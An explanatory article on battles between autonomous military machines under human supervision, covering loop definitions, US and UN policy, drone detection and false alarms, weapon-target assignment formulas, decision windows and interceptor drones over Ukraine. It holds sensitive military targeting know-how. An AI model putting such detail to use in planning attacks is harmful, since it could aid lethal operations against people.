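# Battles between autonomous military robots under remote human supervision

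## What a supervised battle between machines is

A supervised battle between machines is combat in which uncrewed systems (vehicles, aircraft or vessels with no person aboard) choose and attack enemy uncrewed systems on their own, while people watch from a distance and can intervene. These supervisors decide where and when to send the machines, and can call them off. They take no part in individual engagements, each of which is one attack on one target, from detecting the target to checking whether the attack destroyed it. Much of the hardware exists and some of it has seen combat, but a whole battle of this kind is still a forecast.

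An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, already predicted that "in wars of the future, drones will fight other drones." It seems to date from early 2024, since it places the blunting of Ukraine's southern counter-offensive in "last Fall". The essay argues that armies will move humans out of the fighting as robotics improves, because humans are slower and less hardy than robots. The person who now operates the weapon, and so is "in the loop", will instead supervise it from "on the loop", and the side that writes the better code will win. The evidence for this is thin. The essay reports that uncrewed fighter aircraft regularly beat crewed ones in flight simulations, which are a narrow test and cover only aircraft. It also urges the United States and its allies to field very large numbers of cheap machines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that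 code alone decides who wins.

In the Hoover essay, the person "on the loop" writes the algorithms and makes no operational decisions once the fighting has begun. More commonly, the phrase means a person who watches the machine during the fight and can stop an attack. The supervisor in a machine battle monitors autonomous machines from a distance and can halt or redirect them while they fight. A battle with only a programmer behind it, who finished work six months earlier, would therefore be unsupervised even if the code were good.

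### Three degrees of control, shown on one drone

Suppose a radar detects an attack drone heading for a power station. A crew launches an interceptor drone, a small uncrewed aircraft designed to destroy other uncrewed aircraft. The amount of work the crew does after launch can vary greatly.

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon over a data link, and the machine does not attack unless that person acts. The pilot of an interceptor drone, for example, watches its camera feed, judges that the shape ahead is an enemy drone, flies up to it and sets off the charge.

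Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Software on an interceptor compares sensor data with a stored description of enemy drones, selects one object, steers towards it and triggers the charge. The supervisor sees on a screen which object the software has selected, and the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor breaks it off.

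Full autonomy can involve the same aircraft and software, but once the crew has activated the interceptor, no one can intervene or needs to. There may be no data link, or the attack may be over before anyone could react.

These arrangements are usually called human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. "In the loop" covers more than remote control. A crew member might mark an attack drone on a screen as the target and leave the whole chase to the software. The machine then does most of the flying, but the human is still in the loop because there is no attack unless a person chooses the target.

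A single flight can pass through several of these conditions. For example, a pilot may fly the interceptor out, hand over to the software for the last few hundred metres, and then lose the link. So it often makes more sense to ask who controls a particular step than to call a whole aircraft autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make this point using the US military's six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software that tracks a target a person has already found worries them much less than software that finds a target for a person to track, because in the second case the software has judged that the object is an enemy.

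An attack can be both fully automated and supervised, although people sometimes think the two terms contradict each other. Machines carry out every step of such an attack, and a person can interrupt them. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, compares this to a car on cruise control, which holds its speed without help until the driver takes over.

If the operator is distracted or absent, attacks that need approval do not take place, but attacks that the operator can only veto all go ahead, including the mistaken ones. How useful a veto is therefore depends on how much time and information the supervisor has. The decision window, the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which an attack on it can still succeed, is often short and may last only seconds. To prevent a wrong attack, the supervisor has to notice the error and react within that window.

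*Warfare* treats the line between on the loop and out of the loop as a matter of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, but *Warfare* classes it as out of the loop because it selects and engages its own targets while it is on. It also classes Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, as out of the loop because no person can monitor and react as fast as the machine, even though both systems may allow for human control.

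That argument is hard to answer for a single shot, but it is weaker for a battle, which consists of many engagements. A supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first wrong attack may still be able to prevent the next twenty, but only if they can communicate with the machine.

### What governments mean by "autonomous"

The most widely quoted official definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote at length, expressly includes weapons whose operators supervise and can override them, so adding a supervisor does not make a weapon less autonomous under the Directive. Weapons that engage only the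 individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, including many guided missiles, are classed separately as semi-autonomous. The Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up an approval procedure, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

Other writers use the same words for different things, which makes it easy to misread a claim about what a weapon can do.

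| Who does what | Usual phrase | Directive 3000.09 | *Warfare* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers and fires | In the loop | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| A person picks the target, the machine completes the attack | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | On the loop, "semi-autonomous" |
| The machine picks and attacks, a person can stop it | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Out of the loop in the case of the sentry gun |
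| The machine picks and attacks, nobody can stop it | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

Governments also disagree about what "autonomous" means. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. No existing weapon came near that standard, so the promise restricted Britain very little. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition served a political aim, and they note that British doctrine of 2022 softened it. France has set a similarly demanding standard, under which a weapon must be able to change its own rules of operation. The interceptor in the example above, with fixed software and a supervisor at a screen, would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the British definition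 of 2017 or the French one.

Scholars who have tried to write a better definition have run into the same trouble. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that no state could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites its own programming, because nobody could test it properly beforehand, so adopting the definition would settle the legal argument in advance. This objection is stronger against weapons that learn in the field than against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which makes rule-changing optional. Their definition also allows for a human in, on or out of the loop, so it separates autonomy from supervision, as the Directive does.

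A group of government experts at the United Nations has worked on shared wording for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2025 the chair's draft described weapons that "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, listed the word "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. By December the draft circulated as CCW GGE LAWS (2025) had "identify, select, and engage". If a weapon must do all three to fall under this wording, one whose operator identifies the target may not be covered.

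The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Express Tribune, 2026) says 128 countries backed the report. That is real progress, but it falls short of an agreed legal definition. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, the chair called the key paragraph a "working characterization", and Turkey said it regards the paragraph as descriptive and does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

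The chair also distinguished between attack planners picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation, and naming a category and letting the system determine which objects within it to attack. An order to destroy the four ground robots behind a certain barn would be the first kind, and an order to destroy any enemy robot in the valley would be the second. A weapon that can carry out the second order without an operator's intervention stays within the characterization. The Directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in much the same way.

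### Machine targets and human targets

How autonomous a weapon is and what it attacks are separate questions, though public argument about "killer robots" tends to treat them as one. A remotely controlled drone that chases a soldier has little autonomy and a human target, while a naval gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile is highly autonomous and its target is a machine. Most of the moral alarm is about highly autonomous weapons that attack people. In a battle between machines, highly autonomous weapons attack other machines, so arguments about autonomous attacks on people do not automatically apply.

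Lundgren and Wood argue that machine targets raise fewer problems. Software is generally better at recognising the distinctive physical markers of a type of vehicle or missile than at judging whether a person is a combatant. An incoming missile also cannot be a civilian or be trying to surrender. If the target has nobody aboard, the attack itself kills nobody, and Lundgren and Wood consider regulation less urgent.

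The argument depends on the target being a machine with no one in or near it. Lundgren and Wood point out that weapons used against equipment can kill people, sometimes by design, since tanks and aircraft have crews. Falling wreckage can also kill, so an interceptor that destroys a drone over a town may kill a resident. And a ground robot can resemble a small crewed vehicle, so a target identified as a machine may have people inside.

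The UN wording does not exempt weapons used against other machines. The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE LAWS) included a provision that a weapon is not excluded from its characterization of such systems because someone can use it merely to damage or destroy objects. The September 2026 version, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and the chair stressed that a system's capability counts, rather than its design purpose. An interceptor with an explosive charge would probably qualify even if its makers meant it only for use against drones. Lundgren and Wood call this far too broad because falling debris makes almost any such weapon capable of killing.

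The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and only to restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported in November. Predictable weapons that attack only other machines would remain lawful under that proposal, within limits. No treaty contains such a rule yet. The review conference in Geneva that month gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

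### How things stand in late 2026

Robots already fight other robots, mainly in the air over Ukraine and mostly under remote control. The best-known ground operation there, near Lyptsi in December 2024, put no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, but soldiers piloted the machines, as Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026) describes. The machines overran Russian positions, so they were fighting an army rather than other machines. Most systems labelled "autonomous" still depend heavily on human oversight, according to SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars* (2026). Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not widely deployed, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Autonomy has gone furthest in defence against incoming aircraft and missiles, and ships have for decades carried guns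 that can fire at them automatically. Such attacks leave almost no time for a human decision, and identification can rely largely on the target's speed and direction, which radar can measure.

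## How one machine finds, identifies and attacks another

An engagement between two machines has seven steps. Classification (determining a machine's type) and identification (determining whose it is) are separate because software can classify a machine correctly but misidentify its owner. A person does much of this work under remote control, while software does all of it under supervised autonomy.

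| Step | What does it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar, camera, microphone or radio receiver | An alarm with a direction, sometimes a distance |
| Track | A filter that combines successive measurements | Position, speed and predicted path |
| Classify | Software trained on examples | A type, such as "quadcopter", with a probability |
| Tell friend from enemy | Coded radio replies, notified routes, shared maps | Friendly, hostile or unknown |
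| Assign a weapon | An optimisation algorithm, a fixed rule or a person | A weapon for each chosen target |
| Guide it | A pilot, or software on the interceptor | Steering commands |
| Check the result | Camera, radar or a second drone | Destroyed, missed or unclear |

### Detecting and tracking

*EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) lists the weaknesses of each type of sensor for detecting small drones. Radar has a long range and measures distance directly, but a small drone reflects little of the signal, and close to the ground its echo gets lost among others. Radar can also confuse small, slow drones with birds, as *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) notes. Cameras need light and a clear view. Radio receivers, a common means of detection, pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, so they fail against autonomous drones that transmit little and would be much less useful in a battle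 between autonomous machines.

Microphones can detect a drone because its rotors always make noise. The main tone's frequency equals the number of blades on a rotor times its revolutions per second, and there are overtones at multiples of that frequency. A two-bladed rotor turning at 3,300 revolutions per minute produces a tone of 110 hertz. Microphones are cheap and emit nothing an enemy could locate, but their range is short and wind drowns out the sound. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) cites a system that detected drones at up to 80 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers in 1.6 seconds.

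With all these sensors, a more sensitive setting finds more drones but also raises more false alarms. Shulman tested two classifiers on one-second clips of real recordings, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the clips without a drone. A neural network found 93.8% of the drone clips and a simpler classifier found 72.3%. At that 1% rate, a classifier making one decision per second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour from a single microphone. Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row, but this delays detection by several seconds.

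Published accuracy figures can also be too high. The 1,332 drone files in Shulman's dataset came from 257 continuous recordings, so a random split put neighbouring seconds of the same recording in both the training and test sets. When he kept each recording entirely within one set, the simpler classifier's detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5%.

Tracking software then joins the detections into a path. It usually uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and averages this prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is expected to have less error. Shulman's version assumes constant speed and direction, so its estimates are less accurate for a while after a sharp turn. When two drones cross paths, the software may also swap their tracks, which can transfer a "friendly" label to an enemy drone.

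### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the sensors around a base pick up 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile drones and the rest are birds, civilian drones and other harmless things. The classifier flags 95% of the hostile drones (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of the harmless objects (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 hostile drones and misses 5. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless objects, so slightly more than half of its 194 alarms are false.

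Even fairly low error rates produce many false alarms when harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. For nine alarms in ten to be right at the same sensitivity, the classifier could flag only about one harmless object in a thousand. *DroneShield-AI* reports a much higher false-alarm rate, 14.7%, for acoustic detection in cities. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless objects would produce about 1,455 false alarms, and only one alarm in sixteen would be right.

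Requiring a second sensor to agree before the system raises an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second sensor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 90 correct detections and one false one remain. Combining radar with microphones, as *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) does, is attractive because a bird that looks like a drone on radar does not sound like one. But these figures depend on the errors being independent, and an enemy can build a decoy that fools both sensors at once.

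The share of alarms that are false also depends on where a commander switches the system on. If half of the 10,000 objects were hostile, the same classifier would produce 4,750 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Parts of a front line may be closer to that mix than a city is. But many of the other objects at the front are the defender's own drones, and a classifier trained to recognise drones will flag those too.

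### Are machines easier to identify than people?

Lundgren and Wood claim that software identifies machines more reliably than people. This is plausible for the type of machine, since a type has a fixed shape, a known speed range and often a distinctive sound. But a defender also needs to know whether the machine is armed and which side it belongs to.

Decoys make targets harder to identify. Russia launches decoys of painted foam and plywood alongside its attack drones, and the two are indistinguishable in the sky, according to a New York Times report summarised in bb.lv's *Москва девятикратно увеличила число запущенных по Украине дронов* (2025). A Ukrainian air force spokesman said about 40% of the drones launched were decoys, according to Censor.NET's *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian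 air defenses* (2025) describes wooden aircraft carrying devices that make them appear on radar as large transport planes. Because of such deception, Ukrainian crews sometimes fired 30 to 40 shells, costing about $9,000 each, at one drone without hitting it. Ukraine also uses decoys, and some of its jet-powered ones resemble missiles on radar, according to Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*, which cites CNN.

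A defender who learned to recognise decoy drones could not safely ignore them. Russia's Gerbera began as a cheap decoy, but Ukrainian military intelligence says an enlarged version carries a 25-kilogram warhead, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. Russia also uses the Gerbera to collect signals from air defences, and wreckage found in February 2026 suggested that one had carried a smaller attack drone, according to Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană*. Identifying the airframe correctly would therefore not be enough to decide whether a drone is worth an interceptor. Sound can sometimes reveal whether a drone carries a load, but *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* notes that earlier methods worked only for particular models and did not account for the drone's distance from the microphone.

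Camouflage such as netting or paint makes a machine harder for sensors to detect, so the typical error is to overlook an enemy rather than misidentify it. Ground robots probably benefit most, since they can stop under trees with their motors off, while a drone in flight always makes noise.

The hardest problem is telling which side a machine is on, because cameras and radar can't measure allegiance. Russian and Ukrainian units have both flown the same commercial quadcopters, such as DJI's Mavic, and even a classifier that identified every model correctly would give both sides' drones the same label. Captured equipment is harder still, because all its physical markers indicate the wrong side. A machine therefore has to establish allegiance from a coded radio reply, a route announced in advance, or a shared map of friendly machines. Each of these can fail. A transmitter may reveal the drone's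 position, an enemy may capture the code along with the machine, and a neighbouring unit may never receive the announcement.

Forces in Ukraine often fail to tell their own drones from the enemy's. Both sides rely on detection and jamming equipment that has no built-in way to distinguish them, according to Defense Mirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine*, which draws on a Russian outlet. Ukrainians have also jammed their own aircraft because Russia's Zala and Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones have used the same radio frequencies, Sinéad Baker reported for Business Insider. Some soldiers cut the control cable of any fibre-optic drone they find, and one said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for this, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*. A manufacturer quoted in that article calls friendly fire and friendly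 jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. Another manufacturer, DevDroid, reports only small accidents with its ground robots.

Human anti-drone crews sometimes target their own side's drones, often after deciding in seconds. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, blames the very short time crews have to identify a target, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. Software would decide faster, but it would make the same mistakes without better information. Ukraine's Delta battle-management system provides some of that information through a map layer that tracks Ukrainian drones, but only those whose positions reach it.

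Lundgren and Wood's claim holds best where a target's type and behaviour show which side it is on, as with a missile flying at a ship. It is much weaker where both armies fly similar drones over the same few kilometres.

### Assigning weapons to targets

When several enemy machines arrive at once, the defender has to divide a limited stock of weapons among them. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard form, which minimises the expected value of the targets that survive:

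minimise Σᵢ aᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every weapon type j, where each xᵢⱼ is a whole number, zero or more.

Here aᵢ is the value of target i, which for a defender can mean the damage the target would do. The chance that one weapon of type j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ, the number of such weapons sent against it is xᵢⱼ, and the number available is Dⱼ. The product is the chance that target i survives all the weapons sent against it.

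Suppose three interceptors, each with a 60% chance of a kill, face two attack drones valued at 10 and 5 according to the danger they pose. Sending all three at the first drone leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.4³ + 5, or 5.64. Sending two at the first and one at the second leaves 10 × 0.4² + 5 × 0.4, or 3.6, which is the lowest of any division. Concentrating on the more dangerous drone does worse because the third interceptor adds little to the chance of destroying it.

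There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign twenty interceptors to twenty targets, and no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, so practical systems approximate. One common method assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it lowers the total most. This finds the best answer in the small example. Norkin instead uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum, then replaces the resulting curve with short straight lines so standard software can solve the problem to a chosen accuracy.

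The formula has variants for different aims. A commander can require that a particular target have no more than a 1% chance of surviving, which would take six of the interceptors in the example. Norkin also adds the cost of the weapons to the quantity the formula minimises, so that the software does not use an expensive missile on a target of little value. A probable decoy can then be given a lower value that is still above zero.

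The basic formula assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. This is doubtful for ten interceptors with identical software, because whatever makes one miss may make them all miss. The formula also needs realistic kill probabilities. If planners assume 80% and the true figure is 50%, two interceptors will succeed 75% of the time instead of the expected 96%.

A central computer is convenient for this calculation, but its loss would leave all the weapons without assignments. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for machines that detect only some of the targets, have data only on their own weapons and can communicate only with their neighbours. Each machine bids for a target according to how much its weapon would lower the total, and the network accepts all bids that do not conflict. Unlike the auction method it builds on, it can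 assign several weapons to one target. In simulations, it did better than the methods it was compared with and needed less communication, which matters because transmissions give away positions.

### A learned policy against hand-written rules

Software can also learn by trial and error which targets to attack first. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 explosive drones attacking three zones of unequal value, defended by four fixed weapons. The weapons needed time to turn and half a second to recharge. The defender received noisy positions and sometimes wrong estimates of each drone's size and explosive power. At each step, the software chose a target for every weapon. When a drone hit a zone, the software lost points in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value.

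The baseline was a hand-written rule that ranked drones by explosive power, distance from the zones, and the zones' size and value. Across 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 52.14% under the rule and 40.70% under the learned policy, a reduction of about 22%. The learned policy also kept the weapons locked on a target 66.81% of the time, compared with 53.29% under the rule, and used them more.

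That is a clear gain over one rule, but Palmas did not compare the policy with a solver for the assignment problem. The attackers followed paths fixed in advance, so they could not react to the defence, and there were no decoys. Palmas intends the software to support a person who approves or changes its recommendations. But the arena was only 200 metres square and the fastest drones could cross it in about seven seconds, so a person could hardly review the choices for four weapons one by one.

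### Guidance and the check afterwards

An interceptor has to fly to where the target will be. If the target stays at the same bearing while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course, so guidance software steers to keep the bearing constant. A ground radar or a pilot usually brings the interceptor close, and its own camera may take over for the last stretch. Assigning interceptors to targets and guiding them there affect each other, but solving both problems together in real time is too hard at realistic scales, according to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025). Practical systems therefore fix the assignments or update them only at intervals. If a target turns sharply between updates, its interceptor may be badly placed to reach it.

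Guidance can also fail because the camera loses the target, jamming cuts the link to the pilot, or the target defends itself. The Kyiv Independent reports that the enlarged Gerbera has a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*, from September 2026, reports that Russian drones have begun firing nets at interceptors.

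After an attack, a person or a machine has to determine whether it worked. A drone that disappears from radar may have been destroyed, or it may have dived behind a hill. If the defender wrongly records a kill, the drone continues unopposed, and if it wrongly records a miss, it wastes another interceptor.

People also have reasons to report kills that did not happen. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reports that Russian soldiers have shot down their own drones and passed them off as Ukrainian to collect rewards. The outlet is Ukrainian and state-backed, though it cites The Moscow Times. Official totals are no more reliable. La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* notes that nobody could independently verify Russia's claim to have downed 1,336 drones in one night. Software that estimates kill probabilities from such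 reports would send too few interceptors.

### How long the decision window lasts

All the steps up to launch have to fit into the decision window. Suppose radar detects a drone 5 kilometres away, flying straight at the defended point at 50 metres per second. The defender must stop it at least 1 kilometre out, using an interceptor that flies from the defended point at 80 metres per second. The drone takes 80 seconds to cover the 4 kilometres to that line, and the interceptor takes 12.5 seconds to reach it. The defender must therefore launch within 67.5 seconds of detection.

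The time between detecting a drone and the latest moment to launch an interceptor is (R − S)/v − S/u, where R is the detection distance, S the distance at which the drone must be stopped, v the drone's speed and u the interceptor's. This leaves out the time the interceptor needs to take off and accelerate.

| Drone speed | Drone reaches the 1 km line after | Latest launch | Attempts possible one after another |
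|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 80 s | 67.5 s | 3 |
| 139 m/s (500 km/h) | 29 s | 16 s | 1 |
| 167 m/s (600 km/h) | 24 s | 11.5 s | 1 |

The last column assumes that the first interceptor launches on detection and each later one launches as soon as the previous one misses. If the defender fires up to three interceptors in turn at the slow drone, each with a 60% chance of hitting, the chance that one hits is 94%. Firing all three at once gives the same probability, as Norkin shows, but always uses three interceptors, while firing in turn uses 1.56 on average. Against a drone flying at 139 metres per second, the defender has no time for a second attempt and must either fire several interceptors at once or accept a 60% chance. An interceptor that misses such a drone cannot turn round and catch it, because the drone is faster.

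Identifying a target and approving the launch use up part of the same window. If each launch against the slow drone waits 10 seconds for a decision, there is time for two attempts instead of three. Against the faster drones, a supervisor who takes 20 seconds to decide misses the only chance to launch.

Earlier detection usually gives more time than a faster interceptor. An extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds against a drone flying at 50 metres per second and 7 seconds against one at 139, while doubling the interceptor's speed adds about 6 seconds in both cases. If the radar first picks up the drone at 3 kilometres, perhaps because it flies low, the time available shrinks to 27.5 seconds at 50 metres per second and to less than 2 seconds at 139.

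Ukraine's interceptor programme has had to deal with this increase in speed. Its 2024 competition was for interceptors that could engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres per hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. By October Russia was launching more than 4,000 a month, according to the Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted by Kyiv Independent, which gives speeds of up to 600 kilometres per hour. Having less time to respond probably contributed to the decline, but many interceptors were also too slow to catch a jet, and the figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

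## Fighting in the air

Most fights between robots take place in the air over Ukraine, where crews send interceptor drones, mostly flown by remote control, against Russian attack and reconnaissance drones every day. Several countries are also developing uncrewed combat jets that can carry the same missiles as crewed fighters. These jets have shot down target drones in tests, but none is known to have fought another uncrewed aircraft in war.

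### Why the air suits autonomy

A drone a few hundred metres up can usually fly straight at its target, while a ground robot has to get round ditches, mud, rubble and wire, so the software that steers a drone has fewer obstacles to recognise. Engineers can also model a wing moving through air much better than a wheel moving through mud, which makes practice in a simulator more useful for aircraft.

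The background is also simpler, because a drone seen from below is a small dark or warm object against the sky, and software can search for anything that moves there. This helps less when the camera looks down on a drone flying low over a forest or a town, and in cloud a camera may detect nothing.

Winged aircraft are also fairly predictable because they can't stop or reverse. One second into a sharp turn at three times the acceleration of gravity, an aircraft is about 15 metres from where a straight course would have taken it, whatever its speed. Tracking software therefore has only a small area to search. A ground vehicle is slower, but it can hide by stopping behind a wall.

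Short reaction times make autonomy more useful in the air, but no easier to achieve. These times vary widely. A missile fired from 60 kilometres away can leave a minute or more for a decision, while the last part of a close interception may take two seconds.

### How an interceptor drone reaches its target

An interception usually begins with a radar track, which the crew uses to fly the interceptor towards the Russian drone's path. Once the target appears on camera, the pilot checks that it is Russian, then either flies the interceptor into it by hand or lets homing software steer the final approach.

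As of late 2026, this final approach is often the only automated step. Interceptions that use homing software are therefore semi-autonomous as Directive 3000.09 defines the term, and the rest are remotely controlled.

The final approach is the most useful step to automate because a pilot's delay does the most harm there. Suppose a pilot reacts to the camera picture 0.3 seconds late. An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second, chasing a propeller drone flying at 50, closes the last 500 metres in about 17 seconds. The gap shrinks by 9 metres during the delay, so the pilot still has time to correct the course.

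A jet-powered drone flying at 139 metres per second is too fast for the same interceptor to catch from behind, so the interceptor has to approach it roughly head-on. The last 500 metres then take 2.3 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 66 metres during the pilot's delay. Software on the interceptor avoids the radio link's delay and can keep steering if jamming cuts the link.

Homing software can't fully make up for an interceptor's lack of speed. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that crews told the BBC some Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, have become too fast for Ukrainian interceptors.

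Russia is also trying to build drones that dodge interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a Russian video in which one reconnaissance drone, the Zala Z-61, supposedly evades sixteen interceptors. The video is poor evidence of this. Defence24 thinks it combines recordings of several drones, since a unit's marking appears in only some of the clips. Most clips end just as the interceptor arrives, so some of the attacks may have succeeded.

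### How many drones Ukraine stops

The latest figures come from the General Staff of Ukraine's armed forces. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the October count. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* covers early November, and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* covers a single week later in November.

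| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | Stopped, all types | Stopped, jet-powered | Stopped, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| 1–10 November | 3,519 | 87% | 83% | 91% |
| 22–28 November | Over 1,900 | 83% | 77% | 91% |

These combat results combine everything Ukraine used: aircraft, missiles, mobile gun crews, jamming and interceptor drones. None of the counts separates out the interceptor drones, so they don't show what share of Russian drones the interceptors destroyed or how often an interceptor hits its target. The October count covers only Shaheds, while the November counts include decoys.

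Ukraine's results against jet-powered drones improved strikingly in early November. Defence24 considers it highly likely that Ukraine achieved this by reorganising its defences around interceptor drones, but notes that Ukraine has not disclosed its methods. The explanation is plausible, but better weather, different Russian routes or more missiles could also have contributed. By late November the interception rate had fallen again, and President Zelenskyy put it at about 70% in a BBC interview that month.

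Even if interceptors accounted for most of the drones stopped, a high share of drones stopped would not prove that each interceptor is accurate. To stop 77% of drones with one interceptor per drone, crews need a 77% hit rate. With three per drone, a 39% hit rate is enough if one miss does not make the next more likely.

The totals also don't show how much of the remaining danger comes from jets. In the last week of the table, jets were 59% of the drones launched but nearly four-fifths of those that got through, about 255 of some 325. Russia's growing use of jets can therefore lower Ukraine's overall rate even when its defences work just as well against each type. The larger share of jets accounts for about one of the four percentage points lost between early and late November, and poorer results against jets account for the rest.

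Ukraine claims similar success against smaller attack drones closer to the front. The General Staff reported shooting down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones, or 91%, between 29 October and 4 November, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). It again gave no breakdown by weapon, and the figures cover only one week.

### How software learned to dogfight

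Combat between fighters is harder to automate than an interceptor's final approach, because both aircraft are maneuvering to shoot each other. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested whether software could learn this kind of combat in its AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams wrote programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other in one-on-one fights using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, had learned by trial and error over a very large number of simulated fights. It then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

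The program flew with full autonomy, but only in a simulation that favoured it. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, which a real sensor cannot do. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The trials showed that software could manoeuvre and aim faster than a good pilot when it had perfect information. They didn't test whether it could find an enemy aircraft or tell it from a friendly one.

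DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that researchers can load with different flight software. AI programs flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, simulating close and long-range combat while staying within set airspace limits, according to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* (2026) also describes. Soha reports 21 test flights, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres per hour, fast enough to close that distance in 1.1 seconds if they were flying nose to nose.

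DARPA did not announce a winner, so there is no score to compare with the one from 2020. A safety pilot aboard the X-62A supervised the software and could switch it off and take over at any time. Unlike a remote supervisor, the pilot could feel the aircraft turn and needed no radio link to intervene.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, rode in a fighter jet while AI software flew it at more than 550 miles per hour (885 km/h) in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that officials trusted the software with a passenger, but it added little evidence about how the software would perform in combat.

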